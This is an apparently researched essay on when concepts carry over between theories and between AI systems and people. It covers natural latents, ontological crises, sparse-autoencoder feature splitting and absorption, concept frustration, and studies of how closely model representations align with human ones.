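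Chi studies conceptual change between basic categories. She sorts concepts into separate trees for entities, processes and mental states. She tells categories apart by asking whether a description of a thing makes sense, even if it is false. "The glass is green" is false of clear glass but makes sense, while "the baseball game is green" makes no sense, because a game is a process and processes have no colour.

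She argues that classing something too broadly does less harm than putting it in the wrong neighbouring category. A museum visitor who has never heard of a gavial, a relative of the crocodile, will miss some detail if he classes it as an animal, but he will draw false conclusions if he classes it as a mammal. A translator who lacks the exact word would likewise do better to choose a broader term than a neighbouring one. This worked for carbon-14, but it cannot help with "degree of heat", because no broader quantity includes both heat and temperature.

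Chi also explains why refuting a false belief sometimes achieves little. Refutation mostly worked for twelve eighth-grade students, who corrected 71% of their 31 false beliefs about blood circulation after reading a text that directly refuted them. But many students say that coldness flows from ice into water, which Chi considers a category mistake because they are treating a process as a kind of stuff. If a teacher only denies that the ice contains coldness, students may wonder what other stuff it contains. She thinks they first have to learn about a sort of process they have never considered, in which a large-scale pattern arises from many random collisions and nothing in particular causes it.

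A translator may therefore find that a foreign sentence is neither true nor false. Kuhn similarly says that we must ask whether a statement can be true or false before we ask whether the evidence supports it, and that the answer to the first question depends on the vocabulary.

Chi's categories probably overstate how much the change in the concept of heat hinders translation. Black calculated the quantity of heat passing from mercury to water, and his results are still correct for physicists who regard heat as energy in transit. When a concept moves from one basic category to another, the old explanation no longer holds, but the measured amounts can remain valid.

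### Verdicts

The table rates each change by the standards of reference, truth value, inference and explanation. The ratings apply to a translator who may use longer phrases and lists but may not teach the reader a new concept. "Case by case" means the translator has to choose different words on different occasions, which makes the text disjointed.

| Change | Direction | Reference | Truth value | Inferences | Explanation |
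|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added detail (carbon into isotopes) | Old to new | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| | New to old | broader kind only | lost where isotopes differ | lost where isotopes differ | lost where isotopes differ |
| Coalescence (natural and violent motion) | Old to new | kept by a phrase | kept by a phrase | lost | lost |
| | New to old | kept by a phrase | kept by a phrase | lost | lost |
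| Property becomes relation (weight) | Old to new | kept if the place is added | kept near the Earth's surface | kept near the Earth's surface | lost |
| | New to old | kept only near the Earth's surface | kept only near the Earth's surface | kept only near the Earth's surface | lost |
| Differentiation without a surviving parent ("heavy") | Old to new | case by case | case by case | lost | lost |
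| | New to old | case by case | lost when a sentence uses both concepts | lost | lost |
| Cross-classification (planet) | Old to new | kept by a list | kept by a list | lost | lost |
| | New to old | kept by a list | kept by a list | lost | lost |
| Several at once ("alive") | Old to new | case by case | case by case | lost | lost |
| | New to old | mostly lost | mostly lost | lost | lost |

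## Mathematical conditions under which a concept carries over

The test for whether one vocabulary can express another's concept requires access to both, but people who question an AI may know only their own concepts. It would help them to know that some of these concepts have a counterpart in any model that predicts the same observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state the condition a concept must meet to guarantee such a counterpart, and prove that no weaker condition is enough under their assumptions.

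### Two agents who predict the same observations

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model contains observations and latent variables, which are quantities the agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain the observations. Alice and Bob agree on how to divide some of the observations into two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which might come from two places or two times. They give the same probability to every combination of values of *X*₁ and *X*₂. Their latent variables, *A* for Alice and *B* for Bob, may have nothing obvious in common.

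Each agent's latent has to explain the whole connection between the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. For Alice it means that

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = P(*X*₁ | *A*) × P(*X*₂ | *A*),

so once she knows *A*, seeing *X*₁ does not help her predict *X*₂. Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two long series of rolls of a die that may be loaded. Many sixes in the first series are a reason to expect many in the second, but not for someone who already knows how the die is loaded.

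A latent is redundant if either part of the observations is enough to work out its value, so that

*A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. In a picture of a bike, for instance, any small patch of the frame shows the bike's colour.

A natural latent is one that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas in equilibrium as an example. Any sizeable chunk has the same temperature. Someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the motions of the molecules in one chunk by observing those in a distant chunk.

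Their theorem concerns what Alice can guarantee without knowing which latent Bob uses. Suppose *A* mediates. Then *A* is a function of every mediating latent *B* that Bob could have chosen if and only if *A* is natural.

### Why only natural latents come with a guarantee

Suppose *A* is natural and Bob's latent *B* has the value *b*. Because *B* mediates, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given this value, and so are *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂). But both equal *A*, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities can be certain to agree only if neither varies. *A* therefore has a single value whenever *B* = *b*, so *A* is a function of *B*. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* compares the mediating latent to a pipe between the two observations. If the pipe is the only connection, any information present at both ends must have passed through it.

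The converse holds because Bob may choose either *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent. *X*₁ mediates trivially, because someone who knows *X*₁ learns nothing more about *X*₂ by seeing *X*₁ again, and the same argument applies to *X*₂. If *A* is a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of *X*₁ alone and also a function of *X*₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

When both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so translation works in both directions. If Alice's latent is not natural, translation is no longer guaranteed, but Bob may still happen to use a latent that determines the value of hers.

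### Approximation and the biased coin

Real observations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a known result has none. Let *m* be the information that *X*₁ still gives about *X*₂ once Bob knows *B*, and let *r* be the most uncertainty about *A* that remains after seeing only one part of the observations. Then Bob has at most *m* + 2*r* bits of uncertainty about *A* once he knows *B*.

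In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, which tells her whether heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly, so *m* = 0. The median is almost redundant, because the two batches nearly always have the same one. The medians may differ when the coin is close to fair, and on average someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most twice this uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell add that a more careful count of the errors halves the limit.

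The median plays the role of Alice's concept here, and the bias plays the role of Bob's. The exact bias would have worked badly as Alice's concept, and *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* explains why. If Alice has one long run of flips or rolls and Bob has another of the same length, his run doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate. This gives her half a bit of information about the bias, however long her own run was. For any latent, the sum of what Alice and Bob could each still learn about it from the other's observations equals the information the latent carries beyond what their observations share, plus any connection between the observations that it leaves unexplained. A very detailed latent therefore tends to contain something that neither of them can read off alone.

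Exact natural latents are also fragile. In an example from *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, Alice sees a fair coin toss and Bob sees a copy of it, but 1% of the time a fresh toss replaces his copy. Their observations still share 0.955 bits of information, compared with 1 bit without the noise, but there is no longer any informative quantity that both can work out with certainty. The guarantee is therefore most useful for coarse concepts, such as whether a coin favours heads. Such concepts fit the plain questions people would want to ask an AI.

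### Density, weight, temperature and heat

Wentworth and Lorell's conditions are easy to apply to the density of steel, though the example is not theirs. Suppose someone cuts two chips from a uniform steel bar, choosing the size of each independently, and measures their weights and volumes. One chip is 3 cubic centimetres and weighs 24 g, and the other is 5 cubic centimetres and weighs 40 g. Either chip gives a density of 8 grams per cubic centimetre, so density is redundant. Someone who knows the density learns nothing about one chip from measuring the other, so density also mediates between them. Density is therefore a natural latent over the chips.

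The total weight of the two chips, 64 g, is not redundant, because nobody can work it out from one chip. It is also not a mediator, because knowing it makes the chips' weights dependent instead of independent. Someone who knows the total and finds that one chip weighs 24 g can infer that the other weighs 40 g. A reader of the essay *Natural Latents* asked how the theory handles such "synergistic" information, which is present in a whole but not in any single part.

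The same is true of heat and temperature. A cupful of water from a well-stirred bath is enough to measure the bath's temperature but not its total heat, which also depends on how much water the bath holds. If everyone already knows that amount, they can calculate the total heat from the cupful's temperature.

The result also depends on how we divide the observations. *Natural Latents* gives the example of a gas at different times. Chaos soon erases the details of its molecules' motion, but the average energy stays the same and is a natural latent between the earlier and later states. Similarly, if we weigh a steel bar today and again tomorrow, either measurement gives its total weight. Total weight is then redundant, and any latent that explains the match between the two days must determine it.

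The quantity that carries over thus depends on whether people compare parts of a thing or the same thing at different times. A child who repeatedly picks up whole objects finds that each object's weight stays the same, while density becomes useful for comparing pieces. This fits the interviews by Smith and colleagues, in which children who judged weight by feel had little reason to consider the weight of a tiny piece. But the theorem does not guarantee that "heavy" carries over as many of the 5- to 7-year-olds used it, because the block alone did not determine their answers.

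### When the two sides predict different things

The Florentine theory and Black's do not satisfy the premise that both theories make the same predictions. Only Black's could explain the result of mixing water with mercury. The two sides also described some observations differently. The Florentine academy looked for reflected cold where a later physicist would see a loss of heat.

However, the theorem requires agreement only about *X*₁ and *X*₂. The Florentines and Black could agree on the level of alcohol in a glass tube, and both would expect two identical thermometers in the same still bath to show the same level. Temperature is a natural latent over those two readings. If a Florentine's model fully explained why the readings match, it must have contained something that determines the temperature. This may be why "temperature" translates "degree of heat" well in some passages but not in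 others, such as those about mixing or melting. *Condensation and Relevance* describes a related theory, called condensation, that also starts from agreement about a few observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

People would want to question an AI mainly because it predicts better than they do, and where it does, the premise that both make the same predictions fails. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample showing that near agreement is not enough. A million-bit message enters a channel and a million bits come out. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either agent's mind, which is very little compared with the length of the message. For the first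 agent, the message itself is a natural latent containing a million bits. For the second, the natural latent is empty because the input and output have nothing in common. Each latent meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, even though the first contains a million bits more than the second.

The same post constructs latents by a different method that still works when the agents disagree slightly, but its error bound grows with the number of variables. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs, so the agents no longer need to agree on predictions, but they must have the same data. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes tiny mixtures as the main remaining loophole, and notes that the agents could in principle settle the matter by experiment because their predictions differ.

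An experiment would settle the question, but by changing someone's mind and possibly their concepts. A reader of the post on tiny mixtures argued that this is normal, because one short paper with a decisive result can change how researchers divide up their subject. Two old experiments by Fahrenheit started Black on his work in this way. They helped produce the new concepts but did not translate them into the old ones.

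### When only the human concept is natural

Translating an AI's beliefs for people requires a function from the machine's latent to the human concept, which the guarantee provides if the human is Alice and the AI is Bob. The machine's latent must mediate, but it need not be natural. The human concept does not have to mediate, because the first half of the proof uses only its redundancy. For example, the colour of a bike does not explain everything that two patches of a picture have in common, but any model that does explain it must contain the colour.

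The theorem does not ensure the opposite direction, that people can express everything in the machine's latent. The latent may contain far more than the human concept, as a list of molecular motions contains more than a temperature.

An approximate guarantee may be of little use in a case like the SmartVault, which Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss. Suppose two cameras always show the diamond in place, but on 1 occasion in 1,000 it is gone because a thief has tampered with both. Someone who sees the footage then has only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so its presence is very nearly redundant. If the machine's latent mediates exactly, the theorem limits the uncertainty that remains after consulting it to about 0.023 bits, but the uncertainty was already below that limit. A latent that records only what the cameras show, and nothing of the theft, therefore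 satisfies the bound. The bound applies to the average uncertainty over all occasions, and thefts are too rare to raise that average much.

The owners could choose better observations, such as what each of two guards would find on entering the vault. Either guard's report would show whether the diamond was there, even after a theft. But then the premise that the AI and the owners make the same predictions fails, because an AI that has detected the tampering expects the guards to find an empty pedestal, while the owners expect them to find a diamond. We therefore need other grounds to argue that the AI's model represents the theft, such as Christiano and colleagues' argument from prediction.

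### From a guarantee to a method

Like the test for a translation rule, the theorem shows that a function exists but not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have the hard task of working out which words refer to which natural latents. An earlier post, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (johnswentworth, 2024), describes a way to calculate natural latents that nobody has identified in advance. The method draws new values for all the variables at once, but the post presents it only as a solution in principle.

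An older paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), proposes searching for the map directly. It considers an agent whose goal is defined in terms of its model of the world, and who then adopts a better model in which the goal is no longer clearly defined. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

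De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives probabilities for the next state after each action, and for what the sensors show in each state. A map φ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second map does the reverse. To test the maps, we translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back and compare it with the new model's prediction. We do the same in the other direction, and also compare the predictions about the sensors. De Blanc chooses the maps that minimize the total discrepancy.

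He tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four places, then learns there are five. It can move left or right, and its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A program improved random starting maps in small steps. The best result of 10 runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the goal carried over correctly. It matched the second and fourth new places to the second and third old ones. The middle new place had no counterpart, and the map assigned it to each of the old inner places with a probability of about one half.

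This "one half" arises because the old model has no concept for the middle, not because the agent's location is in doubt, since the new model may place the agent there with certainty. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point, but this is not true of the middle place. After a round trip, an agent that started there has a probability of only 0.28 of being in the middle and about 0.36 of being at each neighbouring place.

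The method can be applied to two models that make different predictions, such as those of a four-place and a five-place corridor, but it does not guarantee that the best available map is a good one. De Blanc calls it ad hoc. It assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and it would take too much computation for large models.

### When it pays to split or merge a concept

Wentworth and Lorell, like de Blanc, start with two finished models. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposes a measure of when an agent should redraw its concepts. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*x*), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x*. Suppose an agent divides its record of experience, *I*, into two parts, *P*₁ and *P*₂. Hu treats the parts as concepts if we can recover any one of *I*, *P*₁ and *P*₂ from the other two. The cost of the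 division is its excess information,

Δ = *K*(*P*₁) + *K*(*P*₂) − *K*(*I*),

which counts the bits wasted by describing the parts separately.

Density, which Hu does not discuss, illustrates which divisions score well under the measure. Suppose a record lists the volume and weight of 1,000 steel pieces of random sizes, with 10 bits per measurement. Describing the volumes and weights separately takes about 20,000 bits. But each weight follows from the volume and the density of steel, so the whole record needs only about 10,000 bits for the volumes and 10 for the density. Dividing the record into volumes and weights therefore wastes nearly 10,000 bits, while dividing it into volumes and one density wastes almost none. There would be no such saving with only one piece.

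Hu assigns each new piece of information to an existing concept. Roughly, *X* goes to *P*₁ rather than *P*₂ if *K*(*X* | *P*₁) is smaller than *K*(*X* | *P*₂), where *K*(*X* | *P*) is the length of the shortest description of *X* for someone who already has the concept *P*. Repeating this step can make concepts grow, shrink, split or merge. One of Hu's examples of a merger is the morning star and the evening star, which Greek astronomers first named separately and later recognised as one object.

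Some divisions cannot be redrawn in this way. Take three random numbers *a*, *c* and *z*, and let *b* = *za* and *d* = *z* + *c*, using arithmetic modulo a large prime. We can calculate *z* from either (*a*, *b*) or (*c*, *d*), so it links the two pairs. Hu proves that if we regroup the numbers as (*a*, *c*) and (*b*, *d*), no quantity links the new pairs in this way. The new pairs still share information, but no variable carries it, as with Bob's noisy copy of the coin toss. An agent that grouped the same data differently could therefore lack any counterpart to *z*.

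Hu also suggests that agents could pass on a concept using a small "seed". One agent points out a cat in the first frame of a video, and another extends the concept through the remaining frames. This works only if both have the same video and the same procedure for extending the concept. Hu proves that a short seed can identify a division only if the division has little excess information, which would favour concepts such as density in the steel example. No program can calculate *K* exactly, so the proposed procedures for text replace it with the code lengths that a language model assigns. Hu reports no experiments with these procedures, and it is unknown whether they would lead different AI systems to the same concepts, or to human ones.

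## How far the concepts of current AI systems match human ones

Researchers can give AI systems the tasks that psychologists give people and compare the answers, or they can look inside the systems. A neural network turns each input, such as a word or a picture, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers don't mean the same thing in different systems, so researchers usually compare patterns of similarity between items. A model's pattern correlates with people's if, over thousands of items, the two tend to agree on comparisons such as robins being more similar to sparrows than to hammers.

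A system might share a concept with people, divide it more finely, lack part of it, or draw a boundary that cuts across ours. The size of a correlation does not show which kind of difference remains. A translator can handle finer distinctions much more easily than boundaries that cut across each other.

### Everyday objects

In an odd-one-out task, participants see three objects and choose the one least like the others. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million such choices from AI models, covering 1,854 objects, and derived 66 dimensions that predict the choices. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and gives "animal-related" as an example of a dimension. People usually name a dimension after the objects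 that score highest on it and may not notice what else it covers, so a dimension that looks like a shared concept may not be one.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for hidden differences between human and neural network representations. They compared 4.7 million human choices with 20 million simulated choices from VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The human choices yielded 68 dimensions, and the network's choices yielded 70. The overall patterns of similarity correlated at 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80.

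Mahner and colleagues then searched for pictures that scored high on a human dimension and low on the matching machine dimension, or the reverse. The network's "animal" dimension gave very low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh, perhaps because photographs of animals often include them. Its "string" dimension also included other thin, curvy things. The network often chose the same odd one out as people did but used different dimensions to do so, so its answers alone would not have revealed the difference. VGG-16 is far simpler than current systems, but the example shows that a machine dimension can fit a human label plausibly and still differ from the human concept.

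### Smell, touch and movement

Some differences come from what a system has never experienced. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) rated about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions. These included how exciting a word's meaning is, how much people experience the thing by smell, and how much they experience it by moving the torso. Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agree with each other.

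GPT-4 reached the human level on all seven dimensions not directly about the senses or movement, four of the six sensory dimensions, and two of the five movement dimensions. GPT-3.5 reached it on four of the first seven and on none of the sensory or movement dimensions. Models trained on pictures as well as text matched people better on visual dimensions.

A model may therefore use "flower" for the same things as people do, even though its concept lacks some of what people know from smelling and handling flowers. Translation between the two concepts would then preserve reference but not all inferences.

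### Typical and untypical members

People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have both categories, such as birds, and degrees of typicality within them. They used classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, and embeddings from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings are not public.

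The researchers first used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group each model's embeddings. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical groupings, agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. They then measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with human ratings of how typical the item is. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2. The models thus share the broad human categories, but by this measure they capture little of how typical people find the items within each one.

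Shani and colleagues also compared how people and models trade compression against detail. Their score adds two costs,

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β × distortion,

where *I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits that an item's group gives about which item it is, and distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. The weight β was 1. With eight items in two equal groups, the group gives 1 of the 3 bits needed to pick out an item. With four pairs it gives 2 bits, but the groups are tighter, so distortion falls.

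The models' groups always scored lower, which is better, than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep detail that helps them reason flexibly. But k-means chooses groups to reduce distortion in the model's embedding, and nobody chose the human categories for that purpose, so some of the models' advantage is built into the comparison. The typicality result does not depend on this comparison.

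### Features that split or absorb one another

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts without starting from human categories. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each dictionary entry, called a latent, corresponds to one concept.

A latent may split into several narrower ones when researchers train a larger dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The split adds detail, and a translator can undo it by joining the narrower latents with "or". But the larger dictionary may then have no entry for punctuation in general, even if that is the concept the model uses.

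In absorption, a latent for a general concept leaves out some cases that other latents cover. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary with one latent for India and another for Asia except India. Similarly, a latent for words that start with S may fail on a few of them because other latents cover those words.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a proof by Chanin and colleagues that explains why this happens. Suppose a model represents Asia and India by two directions of length 1, *w*₁ and *w*₂, at right angles to each other. A text about Japan produces the activity *w*₁, and a text about India produces *w*₁ + *w*₂. In a dictionary with separate latents for Asia and India, the Indian text activates both by 1, for a total of 2. In a dictionary where the India latent points along *w*₁ +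 *w*₂, the same text activates only that latent, by √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reproduce the activity exactly, but training penalises total activation and so favours the second, in which the Asia latent does not activate on the Indian text.

In the usual test for absorption, described in *Tree SAE* (2026), researchers train a simple classifier, or probe, to identify a word's first letter from the model's activity, then look for words on which the main latents for that letter fail. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries.

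These odd boundaries may come from the dictionary rather than the model. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as different ways of dividing up the same total, so two dictionaries can list different concepts for identical activity. An "Asia except India" latent is therefore poor evidence that the model has such a concept.

### Concept frustration

A system may also use a concept that people have left off their list. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect such a concept from its effect on the listed ones.

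They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes positions by their distances from the North and South Poles, measured parallel to the surface. This person expects that moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. On a round Earth, however, someone who digs straight down at the equator gets closer to both. If the Earth's radius is 1, the distance to each pole is about 1.57 at the surface and half that at a depth of 0.5, because the path to each pole now follows a smaller sphere. The expected relation fails because the flat-Earther's concepts leave out depth, which affects both distances.

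To measure this, Parisini and colleagues represent each concept as a direction in a model's embedding space. The directions for human concepts come from a network that first predicts those concepts and then answers using only them. The machine directions come from a sparse autoencoder. For two human concepts and one machine direction, they multiply the signs of the three pairwise similarities, and call the triple frustrated if the product is negative. In the example, all three similarities are negative, so the triple is frustrated.

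A plain geometric comparison failed to tell a simulated round Earth from a flat one. The comparison worked when Parisini and colleagues gave more weight to directions that affect the system's prediction. They then tried it on 28,000 news headlines that people had labelled as sarcastic or not. Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both increase with the intensity of feeling. The measured frustration between positive and negative sentiment was higher when the list of concepts left out intensity. The same happened with pictures of gulls and terns when the list left out solid wing patterns. Both results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.0488).

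Frustration shows that a relation differs from what someone would expect from the listed concepts alone. Parisini and colleagues call it a contradiction within the existing ontology, but this is too strong, because three quantities can all oppose one another without contradiction, as hours of sleep, work and leisure do in a day. The remedy is to add the missing concept. Doing so also changed how the network represented the others. In both real tests the researchers hid a concept that people already have, so it is unknown whether the method would find one that people have no word for.

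### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If capable systems all arrived at the same concepts, translation might become easier as they improved. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whether they learn from text or from pictures. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea behind the hypothesis, that images, text and brain activity are all projections of one world.

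Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each one, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counted how many of those pictures had their own captions on the second list. The overlap grew as the language models improved.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more pictures. For one pairing of a vision model with a language model, the overlap between their lists of nearest neighbours was 13.5% with 1,024 items but 0.8% with 15 million. Two language models, or two vision models, still overlapped by 35% to 62% in collections of that size. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. In a large one, it is a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. Agreement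 stayed stable when the list of neighbours always held 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but organise the detail differently. They also tested 55 language models and found that agreement with vision models levelled off among recent models that do better on reasoning tests.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that similarity scores rise by chance as networks get wider and as researchers search more layers for the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 for one that compares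 nearest neighbours. They propose that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a trend because it is applied to the best score over all layers. When they compared fixed layers, similarity of the whole pattern of distances still tended to rise with the size of the language model. They also attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to the size of the collection, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. They think the studies conflict mainly because some test whether models agree on distances and others test only whether they agree on neighbours. Models that agree on every distance must also agree on neighbours, but the reverse is not true. The original hypothesis is that models converge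 on the same distances, while its main evidence supports only convergence on neighbours. Shi and colleagues regard convergence of the whole pattern as an open question.

Other researchers differ on what the agreement means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models converge to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models with random parameters were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Much of a high similarity score can therefore come from the models' shared design rather than from anything they learned about the world.

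All these tests compare models with one another. Even complete convergence among them would leave open whether people have the same concepts.

### What a high similarity score leaves open

A system could match people closely and still have one concept where they have two. Suppose one system judges objects by weight, *w*, and another by an equal blend of weight and density, (*w* + *d*)/2, with both quantities scaled to have the same spread. If weight and density have a correlation of ρ among the test items, the two systems' judgements correlate at

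√((1 + ρ)/2).

When ρ is 0.9, the correlation is about 0.97, which looks like near-perfect agreement. Testing more items of the same sort would not change it. If the researchers instead chose small dense objects and large light ones, so that ρ was −0.9, the correlation would drop to 0.22. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that two representations can match on one range of inputs and differ elsewhere.

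A single variable can also produce much of the match between human and model concepts. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) traces the agreement between people and most of the models it tested to how concrete a word's meaning is. A score also cannot show whether a feature that responds to both animals and cages represents animals, with some errors, or animals and cages together. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises it as an objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

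Researchers can also make the reverse mistake, using a measurement that merges concepts the system separates. They often locate a concept by comparing a network's activity on pictures with and without it. According to *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), this gives "beard" and "necktie" nearly the same direction in a collection of celebrity photographs, because both appear mostly in pictures of men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that pushing an image generator towards "necktie" also adds moustaches, and argues that the representation alone cannot separate the two concepts. But *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* describes a way to adjust the two directions until they are at right angles, after which an image generator can add one feature with less effect on the other. This suggests that the network probably kept some of the difference that the original method missed. In tests with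 known concepts, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes worked consistently until the correlation between two concepts passed 0.5.

### Tests with conflicting cases

Researchers could adapt the tests that Smith and colleagues gave to children. If a system has fused two quantities into one concept, then on items where the quantities would give different answers, its errors should follow the quantity the question is not about. Adults make such errors too, so researchers would also have to show that the system never uses either quantity consistently on its own. With an AI, unlike a child, they can also alter the internal activity that encodes one quantity and check whether answers about the other change.

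*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such a test. A string of digits such as 911 can be a quantity or just a label. The numbers 199 and 200 are close in value but share no digit in the same place, while 199 and 999 are far apart in value but differ in only one digit. When Marjieh and colleagues asked language models how similar pairs of whole numbers were, a mixture of numerical distance and difference in spelling predicted the answers. Clearer context reduced the mixing but did not remove it, and the mixing also affected a decision in a realistic scenario. But a model that can do exact arithmetic uses numerical value alone in at least some situations, which counts against the idea that it has a single fused concept.

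The same interference appears in models that turn text into embeddings for search. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), similarity followed the spelling of numbers more closely than their value in 19 of 24 models, and large recent models were not reliably better.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested language models on pairs of lengths such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, where the larger number belongs to the shorter length. Accuracy fell when the two lengths were close. The difference between the numbers and the difference between the units predicted the models' choices better than the exact lengths did. Altering the internal activity that carried these two cues changed the models' answers. These models seem to approximate length by combining cues that usually agree with it.

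*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) includes a smaller example from physics. The model had to calculate the force that keeps a 2 kg object moving at 3 metres per second around a circle with a radius of 1 metre. The correct answer is 18 newtons. The question also included the temperature of the track wall, which is irrelevant. When that temperature was 18 °C, the probability the model gave to the correct answer dropped by roughly a factor of ten. The model answered 6 newtons every time, so the drop never changed its answer. This suggests that the model is sensitive to the numeral 18, and gives no reason to think that it confuses force with temperature.

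None of these studies repeats the test with steel and aluminium blocks. *NewtPhys* (2026) tested 66 models that process pictures and text, and found that they had difficulty estimating density. These errors could come from misjudging an object's volume or material, so they do not show that a model treats density and weight as one concept.

### The dispute over scale

One argument that scale closes the gap between AI and human concepts is that human distinctions help to predict what people write, so training a language model favours representing them, and a larger model can represent more of them. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 in the study by Xu and colleagues fits this. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared language models with patterns of meaning in human brain activity and found that similarity rose with model size,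 although size explained only about 21% of the variation. The largest differences concerned whether things are animate. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4 came closest to human judgements of sentences among the models tested, but on sarcasm and slang the models still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The theorem about natural latents also supports the argument, because it shows that a better predictor cannot lose a concept that people can infer from each part of the observations, as long as it makes the same predictions as they do about those observations.

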